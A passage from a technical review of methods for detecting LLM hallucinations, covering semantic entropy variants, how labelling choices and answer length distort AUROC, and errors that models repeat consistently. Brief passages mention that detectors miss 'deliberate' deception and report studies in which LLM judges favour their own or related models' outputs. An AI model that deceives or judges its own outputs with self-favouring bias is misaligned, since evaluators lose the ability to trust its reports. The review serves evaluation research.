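If the answers have nothing in common, their similarity s is 0, both eigenvalues are 0.5 and the score is 0.69, the same as semantic entropy. If they mean the same thing, s is 1 and the score is 0. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 0.33. A full date and a bare year would probably score between 0 and 0.69, so the model would look less uncertain than it does under strict grouping.

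Nikitin and colleagues tested the method in 60 combinations of task and model, with models of up to 70 billion parameters, and report that it outperformed the earlier methods, including semantic entropy. They also prove that it can distinguish cases that semantic entropy cannot. The method may do worse, though, when wrong answers resemble each other. Three sentences giving different invented birthdays are similar in wording and subject, and a measure that counts this as agreement would make the confabulation look more certain. Whether this happens depends on whether the similarity measure detects contradictions as well as shared subject matter.

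### Getting by with fewer samples

Ten answers per question is a lot for many applications, but the standard estimators give little information with very few samples. The entropy is always 0 with one answer, and the counting version can only be 0 or 0.69 with two.

Ciosek and colleagues address this with Bayesian statistics. They start with a range of possible distributions over meanings and use the sampled answers to work out which are most plausible. The score is the average entropy of these distributions, weighted by plausibility. Token probabilities narrow the range further. If "Paris" alone has a probability of 0.9, its meaning has a probability of at least 0.9, so the entropy must be low even if the model has answered only once. The method can also stop sampling early on easy questions and use the saved samples on harder ones.

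According to the published abstract, Ciosek and colleagues needed only 53% of the samples that the 2024 method used to reach the same AUROC. (Another version of the paper gives 59%.) The benefit is largest for very small samples. Averaged over their 12 combinations of model and dataset, with the same number of samples for every question, the AUROCs were:

| Samples | Counting | Weighted by probability | Bayesian |
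|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.703 |
| 2 | 0.677 | 0.685 | 0.749 |
| 5 | 0.765 | 0.765 | 0.781 |

With a single sample there is nothing to compare, so the 0.703 comes from the answer's own probability. This is further evidence that likelihood accounts for part of the performance of some versions of semantic entropy. With five samples the advantage shrinks to 0.016. The method also needs an initial estimate of how many meanings questions tend to have, which Ciosek and colleagues took from 200 separate questions. This adds work, but a developer would have to do it only once.

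Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, also combine Bayesian estimation with early stopping. They report that their method needs about half as many samples as existing methods when few are available, and that it improves AUROC by an average of 12.6% for the same number of samples.

Aichberger and colleagues instead try to make each sample more informative. Their method takes the model's first answer, finds the word whose replacement would change the meaning most, swaps in a likely alternative and has the model continue from there. In an answer about who proposed the theory of relativity, for example, it might change "Albert Einstein" to "Albert Schweitzer". If the model's uncertainty is low, it may correct the error by writing that Einstein, not Schweitzer, proposed the theory. With higher uncertainty, it is more likely to continue as if Schweitzer were right.

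On CoQA, ten answers produced this way had 74% more distinct meanings than ten ordinary samples, but detection barely improved. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, the AUROC was 0.768, compared with 0.767 for ordinary sampling and the corrected formula. The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, where the AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.927.

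## How answers are labelled, and the effect of their length

To calculate AUROC, researchers need a right-or-wrong label for every answer. Checking thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers use a program to label them, but the program makes mistakes. Two studies from 2025 each scored a set of detectors against several kinds of label, and both found that the detectors' ranking changed with the kind of label.

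### Shared words, similarity or an LLM judge

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, give the example of a model that answers "When was *Pride and Prejudice* written?" with "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813".

ROUGE-L looks for the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Here the sequence is one word long. Precision divides that by the 12 words of the model's answer, and recall divides it by the one word of the reference. Most papers combine the two into an F1 score:

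F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 0.15

Researchers then choose a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5, and count every answer below it as wrong. This answer fails both.

Embedding similarity instead compares the embeddings of the two texts. One published threshold is 0.9. A year on its own and a sentence about a novel would probably score below that, but they might pass a lower threshold.

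An LLM judge, such as the GPT-4 labeller in the STARD10 example, would almost certainly pass this answer. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) stresses that the judge only compares texts and does not give its own opinion on what is correct. Austen drafted the novel in the 1790s, so a judge relying on its own knowledge might reject an answer that agrees with the reference.

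Two more of Janiak and colleagues' examples show other ways in which word overlap fails:

| Model's answer | Reference | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall | Same meaning in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pride and Prejudice was … published in 1813 | 1813 | 0.15 | 1 | yes |
| Elevation (shown on a topographic map) | Relief | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 0.50 | 0.50 | no |

The first kind of failure is the most common. With a one-word reference, an answer of n words that contains the reference has an F1 of 2/(n + 1). It passes a threshold of 0.3 only if it has at most five words, and a threshold of 0.5 only if it has at most three. Length alone therefore determines whether a correct answer to such a question is labelled correct.

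Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain that word-overlap scores date from a time when researchers trained systems on each dataset, so the systems learned to answer in the same format as the references. A chat model that replies in full sentences has not learned that format. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that the usual code for BLEU, another word-overlap score, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words. Most of the reference answers in their question sets have one or two words, so even a perfect answer to those questions scores zero.

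Researchers also have to decide which answer to label. Some label the greedy answer, while others label every sampled answer and give the question the majority label, which may differ from the label of the answer a user would see.

### When labelling errors are random

Santilli and colleagues work out how labelling errors affect AUROC. Here a is the share of "right" labels that are correct, b is the share of "wrong" labels that are correct, and A is the true AUROC, ignoring ties.

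The result for random errors assumes that labelling errors are independent of the detector's score, given whether the answer is actually right. This means that among right answers, the scores have the same distribution whether or not the label is correct, and the same is true among wrong answers.

The measured AUROC is the chance that a random answer labelled wrong outscores a random answer labelled right. There are four kinds of pair:

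| Answer labelled wrong | Answer labelled right | Share of pairs | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really wrong | really right | ab | A |
| really right | really right | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| really wrong | really wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| really right | really wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 − A |

Multiplying the last two columns, adding up the rows and subtracting 0.5 gives

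measured AUROC − 0.5 = (A − 0.5) × [ab − (1 − a)(1 − b)] = (A − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

With a = 0.95 and b = 0.90, the last factor, a + b − 1, is 0.85. A true AUROC of 0.80 is then measured as 0.755, and one of 0.70 as 0.67. The factor is the same for every detector, so their ranking stays the same as long as a + b is greater than 1. The gap between the two detectors shrinks from 0.10 to 0.085, which makes it slightly harder to distinguish from a chance difference.

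The factor also depends on the base rate of wrong answers. Suppose a labeller mislabels 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If half the answers are wrong, a and b are both 0.90, and a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. If only one answer in ten is wrong, half the answers labelled wrong are actually right, so b is only 0.50 and 0.80 is measured as 0.65. The same detector and labeller can therefore produce a much lower AUROC on a more accurate model. Ielanskyi and colleagues give a simpler formula, A × (1 − 2p) + p, where p is the chance that a label is flipped. It gives 0.74 in both cases because it assumes equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

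Random errors preserve the order of detectors only on average, so a single test can still rank them wrongly. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated how much a measured AUROC varies with the choice of LLM judge, its prompt and its random sampling. With one judge, the standard deviation reached 0.04, which is as large as many published differences between detectors. The difference between two detectors may vary less than this, because both are scored against the same labels and some of the variation affects them equally.

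### When errors go with the score

Now take eight questions with one-word references. A model gives five right answers, with 1, 2, 3, 12 and 14 words, and three wrong answers, with 4, 10 and 13 words. One detector simply scores answers by length. It puts 10 of the 15 pairs in the right order, an AUROC of 0.67. A second detector ranks the answers like this, from highest score to lowest:

wrong, wrong, right (short), right (long), right (short), wrong, right (short), right (long)

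It orders 12 of the 15 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.80.

ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 labels the two long correct answers as wrong. Under these labels, the length detector orders all 15 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 1, while the second detector drops to 9 pairs, or 0.60. This reverses the ranking of the two detectors in favour of the length detector, whose scores depend on answer length, as do the labelling errors.

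Santilli and colleagues show that the same effect occurs with any property that influences both the labeller's mistakes and the detector's score. If the mistakes tend to agree with the score, the measured AUROC is too high, and if they tend to contradict it, the AUROC is too low. Length is the clearest case, but unusual words could have the same effect because they make an answer less probable, which raises likelihood-based scores, and reduce its word overlap with the reference.

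### Seven labelling methods and 450 human checks

Santilli and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They scored eight detectors on four datasets (TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions) with four models of about 7 billion parameters. They changed only how they labelled the answers, using seven methods. These included ROUGE, two kinds of embedding similarity, an LLM judge (the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5) and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts agree.

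The detectors' ranking depended on the labelling method. Sequence probability, perplexity and probes changed rank the most. Answer length alone was competitive when labels came from word overlap or embedding similarity, but it came last under the LLM judge and AlignScore. Several detectors' scores rose or fell with length, including sequence probability, which is lower for longer answers. The researchers suggest this may explain why LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark, ranked sequence probability so highly.

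Four people judged each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD, to test which labels can be trusted. They judged only whether the answer meant the same as the reference. Labels from the LLM judge and AlignScore matched their judgements best, followed by those from ROUGE-L recall with a threshold of 1. Recall avoids the length problem because extra words don't lower it, but it also passes an answer that lists several possibilities if one of them is right.

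The thresholds caused many of the errors. For ROUGE-L F1 and one of the embedding methods, agreement with human judgements changed sharply with the threshold, and a poor choice gave almost every answer the same label. The best threshold differed between datasets and depended on how wordy the answers were.

These results are strong evidence against using ROUGE-L F1 for models that answer in sentences. They are weaker evidence that the judge is equally accurate for every model in the comparison, because all the human-checked answers came from one model.

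Probes carry an extra risk because they are trained on labels. If the same labeller supplies the training and test labels, a probe can learn the labeller's mistakes and score higher for repeating them. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* reduces this risk by using a Qwen judge for training labels and a Llama judge for test labels.

### The same detectors under ROUGE-L and an LLM judge

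Janiak and colleagues' study gives the size of the changes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without its passages. One set of labels came from ROUGE-L F1 with a threshold of 0.3, and the other from GPT-4o mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, with no worked examples in the prompt, the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, LLM judge | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, LLM judge |
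|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.521 | 0.605 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Length of one answer | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

(Eigenscore and eRank measure how varied a model's activations are, across sampled answers and within one answer respectively.)

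Length was the best detector on both models with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy was the best on both with the judge's labels. The AUROC of semantic entropy also changed less than that of most other detectors, falling by 0.107 on Mistral and 0.036 on Llama when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's.

The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%", the figure for perplexity on Mistral. The AUROC there fell by 0.268, from 0.852 to 0.584. That is 31% of the original score, and 45.9% comes from dividing the fall by the lower score instead. The paper isn't consistent about this, giving the fall in eRank's average on Llama, from 0.765 to 0.638, as 20.2% in one table and 16.7% in another.

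ROUGE-L overstated the performance of some detectors and understated that of others. When the judge labelled the answers instead, Llama's AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets, rose from 0.547 to 0.617 for length-normalised entropy, from 0.715 to 0.725 for perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 for semantic entropy.

The accuracy figures help explain the large changes on Mistral. ROUGE-L marked only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge marked 39.0% correct, so ROUGE-L rejected at least four-fifths of the answers that the judge accepted. If the judge's labels are correct, at most 66% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" labels are correct, so a + b − 1 is at most 0.66. Random errors would then have lowered a true AUROC of 0.584 to 0.56 or less, so they could not have produced perplexity's 0.852.

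The figure of 0.852 has another problem. *The Illusion of Progress* reports that perplexity on Mistral tended to fall as answers got longer, with a correlation of −0.42. If the answers labelled wrong under ROUGE-L were mostly long, high perplexity should have been associated with "right" labels, giving an AUROC below 0.5. None of the paper's AUROCs is below 0.5, even for detectors close to chance, so the researchers may have reversed some scores after seeing the results. In that case, part of the drop would be for a detector that treats low perplexity as a sign of a wrong answer, which nobody would use.

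Five worked examples with short answers made the two kinds of label agree better. With these examples, semantic entropy's average on Mistral fell only from 0.750 to 0.732, although perplexity's still fell from 0.777 to 0.635. The examples probably helped because they made the model's answers look more like the references.

### What the human checks and the repetition test add

Janiak and colleagues also had three people check each of 200 answers that Mistral gave to NQ-Open questions. Of the answers that the LLM judge marked as hallucinations, 73.6% were wrong according to the human labels, compared with 40.1% of those that ROUGE-L marked. Each method caught 95.7% of the wrong answers.

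The researchers chose many cases in which the two labellers disagreed, to study how ROUGE-L fails, so these numbers don't measure how accurate either labeller is on a normal set of answers. The sample supports preferring the judge when the two disagree, but including the easy cases it leaves out would probably raise the measured accuracy of both.

Without worked examples, ROUGE-L's raw scores separated the answers a judge marked right from those it marked wrong with an AUROC of 0.878 on Llama and 0.825 on Mistral, higher than BLEU, BERTScore and two other automatic scores. Because these figures use no threshold, they suggest that much of the damage from labelling with ROUGE-L comes from applying one cut-off to answers of very different lengths.

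The repetition experiment tests the effect of length more directly. Janiak and colleagues duplicated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds words but no information, and recalculated the AUROC:

| Dataset | Original | Repeated once | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.919 |

The original values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's results under ROUGE-L. By the formula above, a correct three-word answer to a question with a one-word reference has an F1 of 0.50. Repeating the answer once lowers its F1 to 0.29, below the 0.3 threshold, so its label changes to incorrect. Repetition may also change the detector's scores, since models usually assign high probability to repeated text. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but it shows that the measured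 AUROC can rise by more than 0.1 without any improvement in detecting false answers.

Researchers can also make a new method look better by choosing a labeller that favours it. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared averaging over several LLM judges with deliberately picking the labels that made each detector look best. Perplexity was among the top three detectors in 12.5% of question-answering tests with averaging, and in 44% with the picked labels. Answer entropy rose from 0% to 19%. If a paper reports only one labeller and doesn't explain why it was chosen, readers cannot rule out that it was picked to favour the new method.

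### Is length itself a good detector?

An answer's length is easy to measure, so it would be a useful baseline if wrong answers were reliably longer. The two 2025 studies disagree about this. Santilli and colleagues found that length ranked last when an LLM judge labelled the answers. Janiak and colleagues found that the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, close to semantic entropy's 0.732.

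Those two averages come from the prompt with worked examples. Without the examples, average length had an AUROC of 0.645 and semantic entropy 0.712. On Llama, semantic entropy was higher by 0.052 with examples and 0.080 without. Average length was therefore close to semantic entropy on only one model and with one prompt. It also takes ten answers to compute, so it requires no less sampling than semantic entropy. The length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.693 on Mistral with examples.

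Differences between models could explain part of the disagreement. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that, with the same prompt, Llama 3.3 70B answered TriviaQA questions in 24.5 tokens on average, Llama 3.1 8B in 8.7 and Mistral-Nemo 12B in 5.5. But both 2025 studies included the same version of Mistral 7B, so the choice of models is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

Refusals are a less likely cause. Janiak and colleagues counted them as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than an answer such as "Paris". This could have made length a better predictor of hallucination for Llama, which refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included examples. But Mistral refused only 11 of 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and average length had its highest AUROC there, 0.750. Santilli and colleagues'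 judge would normally have marked refusals as wrong too, because it could answer only yes or no when asked whether an answer meant the same as the reference.

The prompts seem the most likely explanation. Santilli and colleagues asked for "a single brief but complete sentence", which makes right and wrong answers similar in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible" and showed examples such as "Paris". A model can then reply in a word when it knows the answer and add explanations when it doesn't. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, supports this explanation. Length predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.782 overall, but only 0.449 on targeted questions, where all the answers were short. Interpreting X-rays is very different from answering trivia, but in both tasks length can't separate right answers from wrong ones when they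 are all about equally long.

Other results suggest that answer length should be included as a baseline. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests with averaged judges, length was among the top three detectors in 31% of cases, compared with 12.5% for semantic entropy without length normalisation and 56% with it. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to be longer for nearly every reasoning model tested. This held well below the maximum length, so cut-off answers were not the only cause.

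### Comparing answers of similar length

Even with perfect labels, a detector that only measures length may score well if wrong answers are longer. Janiak and colleagues report that Eigenscore's correlation with answer length is 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, while semantic entropy's is 0.44 on Llama and 0.63 on Mistral. Correlation alone can't show that a detector depends on length, because a good detector will give longer answers higher scores if they are more often wrong.

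Gabriel and Wang allow for this by removing the effect of correctness from both first-token confidence and answer length before correlating them. On PopQA, the correlations shrank from between −0.13 and −0.16 to between −0.02 and −0.04, so nearly all of the link came from wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA, two of the three models kept correlations of −0.17 and −0.18, so their confidence scores had some link with length that correctness didn't explain.

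A more direct test is to compare only answers of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, did this with three recent reasoning models: Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1. They used trivia, olympiad mathematics and two sets of harder questions from many academic subjects. For each model and dataset, they sorted the answers into ten groups by token count, calculated the AUROC within each group and averaged the results:

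| Score | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC at similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| P(True) | 0.567 | 0.556 |

Answer length alone narrowly beat semantic entropy in the ordinary comparison. Among answers of similar length, length scored close to chance, as it should, while semantic entropy lost only 0.018. TokUR, which measures how predictions change when the software slightly alters the model's weights, lost 0.094 and fell from first to third in this table, so much of its advantage in the ordinary comparison came from answer length.

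Mean token entropy and semantic entropy performed almost identically on answers of similar length, even though semantic entropy required ten sampled answers. Braun and colleagues' own method, which combines token entropy with signs of uncertainty in the model's activations, had the highest AUROC in both comparisons, 0.711 and 0.692.

To control for length, *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) matched hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers by length across four models and two datasets. This reduced the AUROC of length alone to between 0.500 and 0.530. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model is given documents to answer from.) *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) divided one model's answers into fifths by length. The hallucination rate rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, but within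 each fifth length barely predicted hallucination, with average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. The study found no consistent link between length and the detectors' scores, so a strong length effect in the data doesn't necessarily mean that detectors rely on length.

Length control also removes useful information. If a model writes longer solutions to harder problems and gets more of them wrong, an application can reasonably treat length as a warning. The ordinary AUROC measures how well a detector works with that information included, while the length-controlled AUROC measures what the detector adds to a token count. A developer deciding whether to pay for ten extra samples needs both.

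### How reliable are LLM judges?

LLM judges seem to make few mistakes on short factual answers. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) checked a small sample by hand, 100 random outputs from three models, and found one disagreement with its judge, over a longer paraphrased answer. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), an LLM judge's errors had a correlation of 0.17 with text length. This judge had to decide whether text was grounded or hallucinated, which is harder than comparing a short answer with a reference, but the result suggests that switching to a judge doesn't always remove the length problem.

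Labels also depend on the judge's prompt. In the 2024 semantic entropy study, the judge had to decide whether a proposed answer "means the same" as the expected one. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared that prompt with one that presents the reference answers as examples and has the judge decide whether the proposed answer is correct. The choice of prompt affected labels substantially, especially on a writing task with many acceptable answers, while the judge's temperature had only a minor effect. They recommend calculating a detector's AUROC separately for several judges and prompts, then averaging. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten added little. Judging all their experiments cost about $40, so using several judges need not be expensive.

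Averaging helps less if the judges share a bias, and the problem is more serious if a judge and a detector use the same model. In the earlier example, semantic entropy's grouping step treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer. If the same model also judged correctness, it might accept "central nervous system" when the reference was "brain". The grouping mistake would lower the entropy and the judging mistake would label the answer correct, so the low entropy would match the label and raise the AUROC. P(True) has a similar weakness if the model that evaluates its own answers also supplies the labels. Santilli and colleagues warn about this overlap, but add that judges' low error rate limits the effect.

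Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour text from their own model or related ones. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own outputs higher scores than expected, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family. Llama 3 8B did the reverse. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones for answers to the same questions and found no significant preference in any of three families. In both studies, the judges rated quality, which depends more on taste than whether an answer matches a reference does.

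*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research linking judges' preferences to perplexity, meaning that a judge may favour text it finds predictable. Detectors based on perplexity or sequence probability also score predictable text as more likely to be correct. If the answering model and the judge find the same wording predictable, the judge's mistakes would favour these detectors over others. None of these studies measured how much this changes an AUROC, but using a judge from a different model family than the answering model is an easy precaution.

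No judge can correct a bad reference answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues looked at the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most, and most had obvious faults. One question is about which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, but the accepted answers include "County of Sutherland" and other names for a district in Scotland. Another is about who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", but the year isn't given. For a third, about what kodkods, margays and caracals are, the reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably with a missing "c". These were the worst cases, so they don't show how common such faults are, but disagreement between judges is an easy way to find questions that need checking.

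Human labels can also be used to correct the results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate a judge's error rates from a human-labelled sample and use them to correct a model's measured accuracy. If the errors are random, AUROC can be corrected in a similar way, by dividing its distance from 0.5 by a + b − 1, which turns the measured 0.755 back into 0.80. But Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using the same correction for different models can reverse a comparison of their accuracy when the judge is better at assessing one of them. For detectors, the human-labelled sample should also be large enough to check whether the judge's errors correlate with the detector's scores or with answer length, because the formula can't correct for either.

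## Errors that repeat and correct answers that vary

Even with perfect labels, AUROC may not measure how well a detector finds the errors it was designed to find. Semantic entropy and similar scores are meant to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that change when the model answers again. But tests usually count every wrong answer, including those the model repeats each time. Correct answers can also vary between samples, which makes them look like confabulations.

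### AUROC as an average over kinds of error

Suppose 70 of a model's 100 wrong answers are confabulations, and the model gives the other 30 every time someone asks. Each wrong answer forms a pair with each right answer, so confabulations account for 70% of the pairs and repeated errors for 30%. Since AUROC is the share of pairs in the right order, the overall figure is a weighted average:

overall AUROC = (share of errors that vary) × (AUROC on those) + (share that repeat) × (AUROC on those)

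Suppose 70% of a model's errors are confabulations and 30% are repeated errors. A detector has an AUROC of 0.92 on the confabulations but can't tell repeated errors from right answers, so its AUROC on the repeated errors is 0.5. Its overall AUROC is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.794. Even if it separated confabulations from right answers perfectly, its overall AUROC would be 0.85.

The same detector's overall AUROC would depend on the model's mix of errors. It would be 0.88 on a model that repeats 10% of its errors and 0.71 on one that repeats half of them, even though the detector is equally good at finding confabulations in both.

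The AUROC on repeated errors can also fall below 0.5. When all ten sampled answers agree, the counting version of semantic entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. A repeated error ties with every right answer whose samples all agree and scores below every other right answer. AUROC counts a tie as half, so if the samples all agree for 80% of right answers, the AUROC on repeated errors is 0.40.

### What the Oxford group says its method will miss

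In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues warn that semantic entropy won't catch wrong facts, faulty reasoning, "deliberate" deception (their quotation marks) or cases where the model's training does not apply to a new setting. They don't count these as confabulations, and in all of them the model could give the same wrong answer every time. They say that semantic entropy can make users "moderately confident" of ruling out a careless error, and that careless errors are a big portion of the total in many settings, though they give no figure in the post. In a University of Oxford press release about the study, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Farquhar says that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones.

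### How detectors do on repeated errors

Tan and colleagues measured this directly. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's wrong greedy answer. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built two kinds of test set from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. In one, all the wrong answers were self-consistent, and in the other, none were. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

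| Detector | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| P(True), bare version | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.749 | 0.886 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.807 | 0.909 |

Semantic entropy was bound to do badly on repeated errors, because Tan and colleagues selected them by agreement in meaning, which is what semantic entropy measures. P(True) and a probe also did clearly worse on these errors, which is more informative because neither method compares sampled answers. The model's probabilities and activations apparently contain less evidence that these answers are wrong.

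The proportion of errors that repeat can also determine which detector scores higher. If a fifth of the errors repeat, the weighted average of the table's figures is 0.798 for semantic entropy and 0.763 for P(True). If half repeat, semantic entropy falls to 0.672 and P(True) only to 0.726. The two are level when about 32% of errors repeat. These averages assume that the correct answers are alike in both kinds of test set. Two papers could therefore report opposite rankings even if the researchers ran both methods in the same way.

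A model can be somewhat uncertain and still give self-consistent answers. Suppose its answer depends on one token, with a probability of 80% for the wrong option and 20% for the right one at a temperature of 1. All 15 samples would then be wrong about 4% of the time. At the temperature of 0.5 that Tan and colleagues used, the wrong option's probability rises to 94%, and all 15 samples would be wrong about 40% of the time. The share of errors that count as self-consistent therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

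Faulty reference answers can also produce self-consistent errors. If a model has learned the right answer but the reference is wrong, the model will probably repeat the right answer and be marked wrong. Faulty references are therefore probably more common among repeated errors than among errors in general.

### Do better models repeat more of their errors?

Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of the total. The overall AUROC is an average of the AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by their shares. Semantic entropy would therefore tend to have a lower AUROC on larger models even if it detected confabulations equally well in all of them.

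Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar pattern in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. Students on a graduate course asked the models each question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in only 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong, although it was about as accurate overall. In a smaller check on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet.

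Multiple choice may exaggerate this kind of agreement. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. Some of the agreement therefore probably came from a preference for a position in the list, which would not arise with free-text answers.

Reasoning before answering may make errors more repetitive as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compares two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so nothing else about each model changes. It measures the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model's wrong answers are 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20, three of the ten pairs match, which gives 0.3.

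Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the two modes failed on different problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. The chance of a match still rose in all nine combinations with enough problems to compare.

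The effect on detection was smaller. With reasoning on, the AUROC of agreement between samples fell from 0.952 to 0.918 for the smaller model on MATH-500, and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks. The larger model showed similar drops. But agreement worked better without reasoning on only three of the five benchmarks, and the difference disappeared when Althoubi compared separate reasoning and non-reasoning models instead of two modes of the same model. The evidence that reasoning makes errors more alike is stronger than the evidence that it makes them harder to detect.

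A model can give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model reliably answered correctly and put them in a different context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the resulting hallucinations were above a certainty threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones. Some errors will exceed any threshold unless the separation is perfect, so this range alone does not prove that these errors are a distinct kind.

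The repetition test is better evidence. For Llama on TriviaQA, high-probability hallucinations in two different contexts overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. Certainty was about as high in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as in a 9-billion one, and sometimes slightly higher. These models answered the plain question correctly, so changing the prompt might expose such errors even where resampling the same prompt would not.

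### Comparing answers across models

Two models may have learned different mistakes, so a second model's answer can reveal an error that the first always repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors.

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a model's disagreement with other models to its disagreement with itself. The sum simplifies to

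total uncertainty = 1 − (average similarity between this model's answers and the comparison models' answers)

Suppose a model answers "1942" in all ten samples and the comparison models all answer "1941". The model's own answers agree with each other, but its total uncertainty is high if the similarity measure treats the two dates as different.

For a fair comparison, Hamidieh and colleagues used ten answers for each score, two from each of five models for the new score and all ten from one model for ordinary self-agreement. The new score had a higher average AUROC on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, but much smaller on mathematics and on TruthfulQA. On SimpleQA's factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where it is still not far above chance.

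Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, score a model's answer by the perplexity a second model assigns to it, which avoids generating extra answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's token entropy. The method worked about as well when the two models were equally capable, which suggests the second model doesn't have to be stronger.

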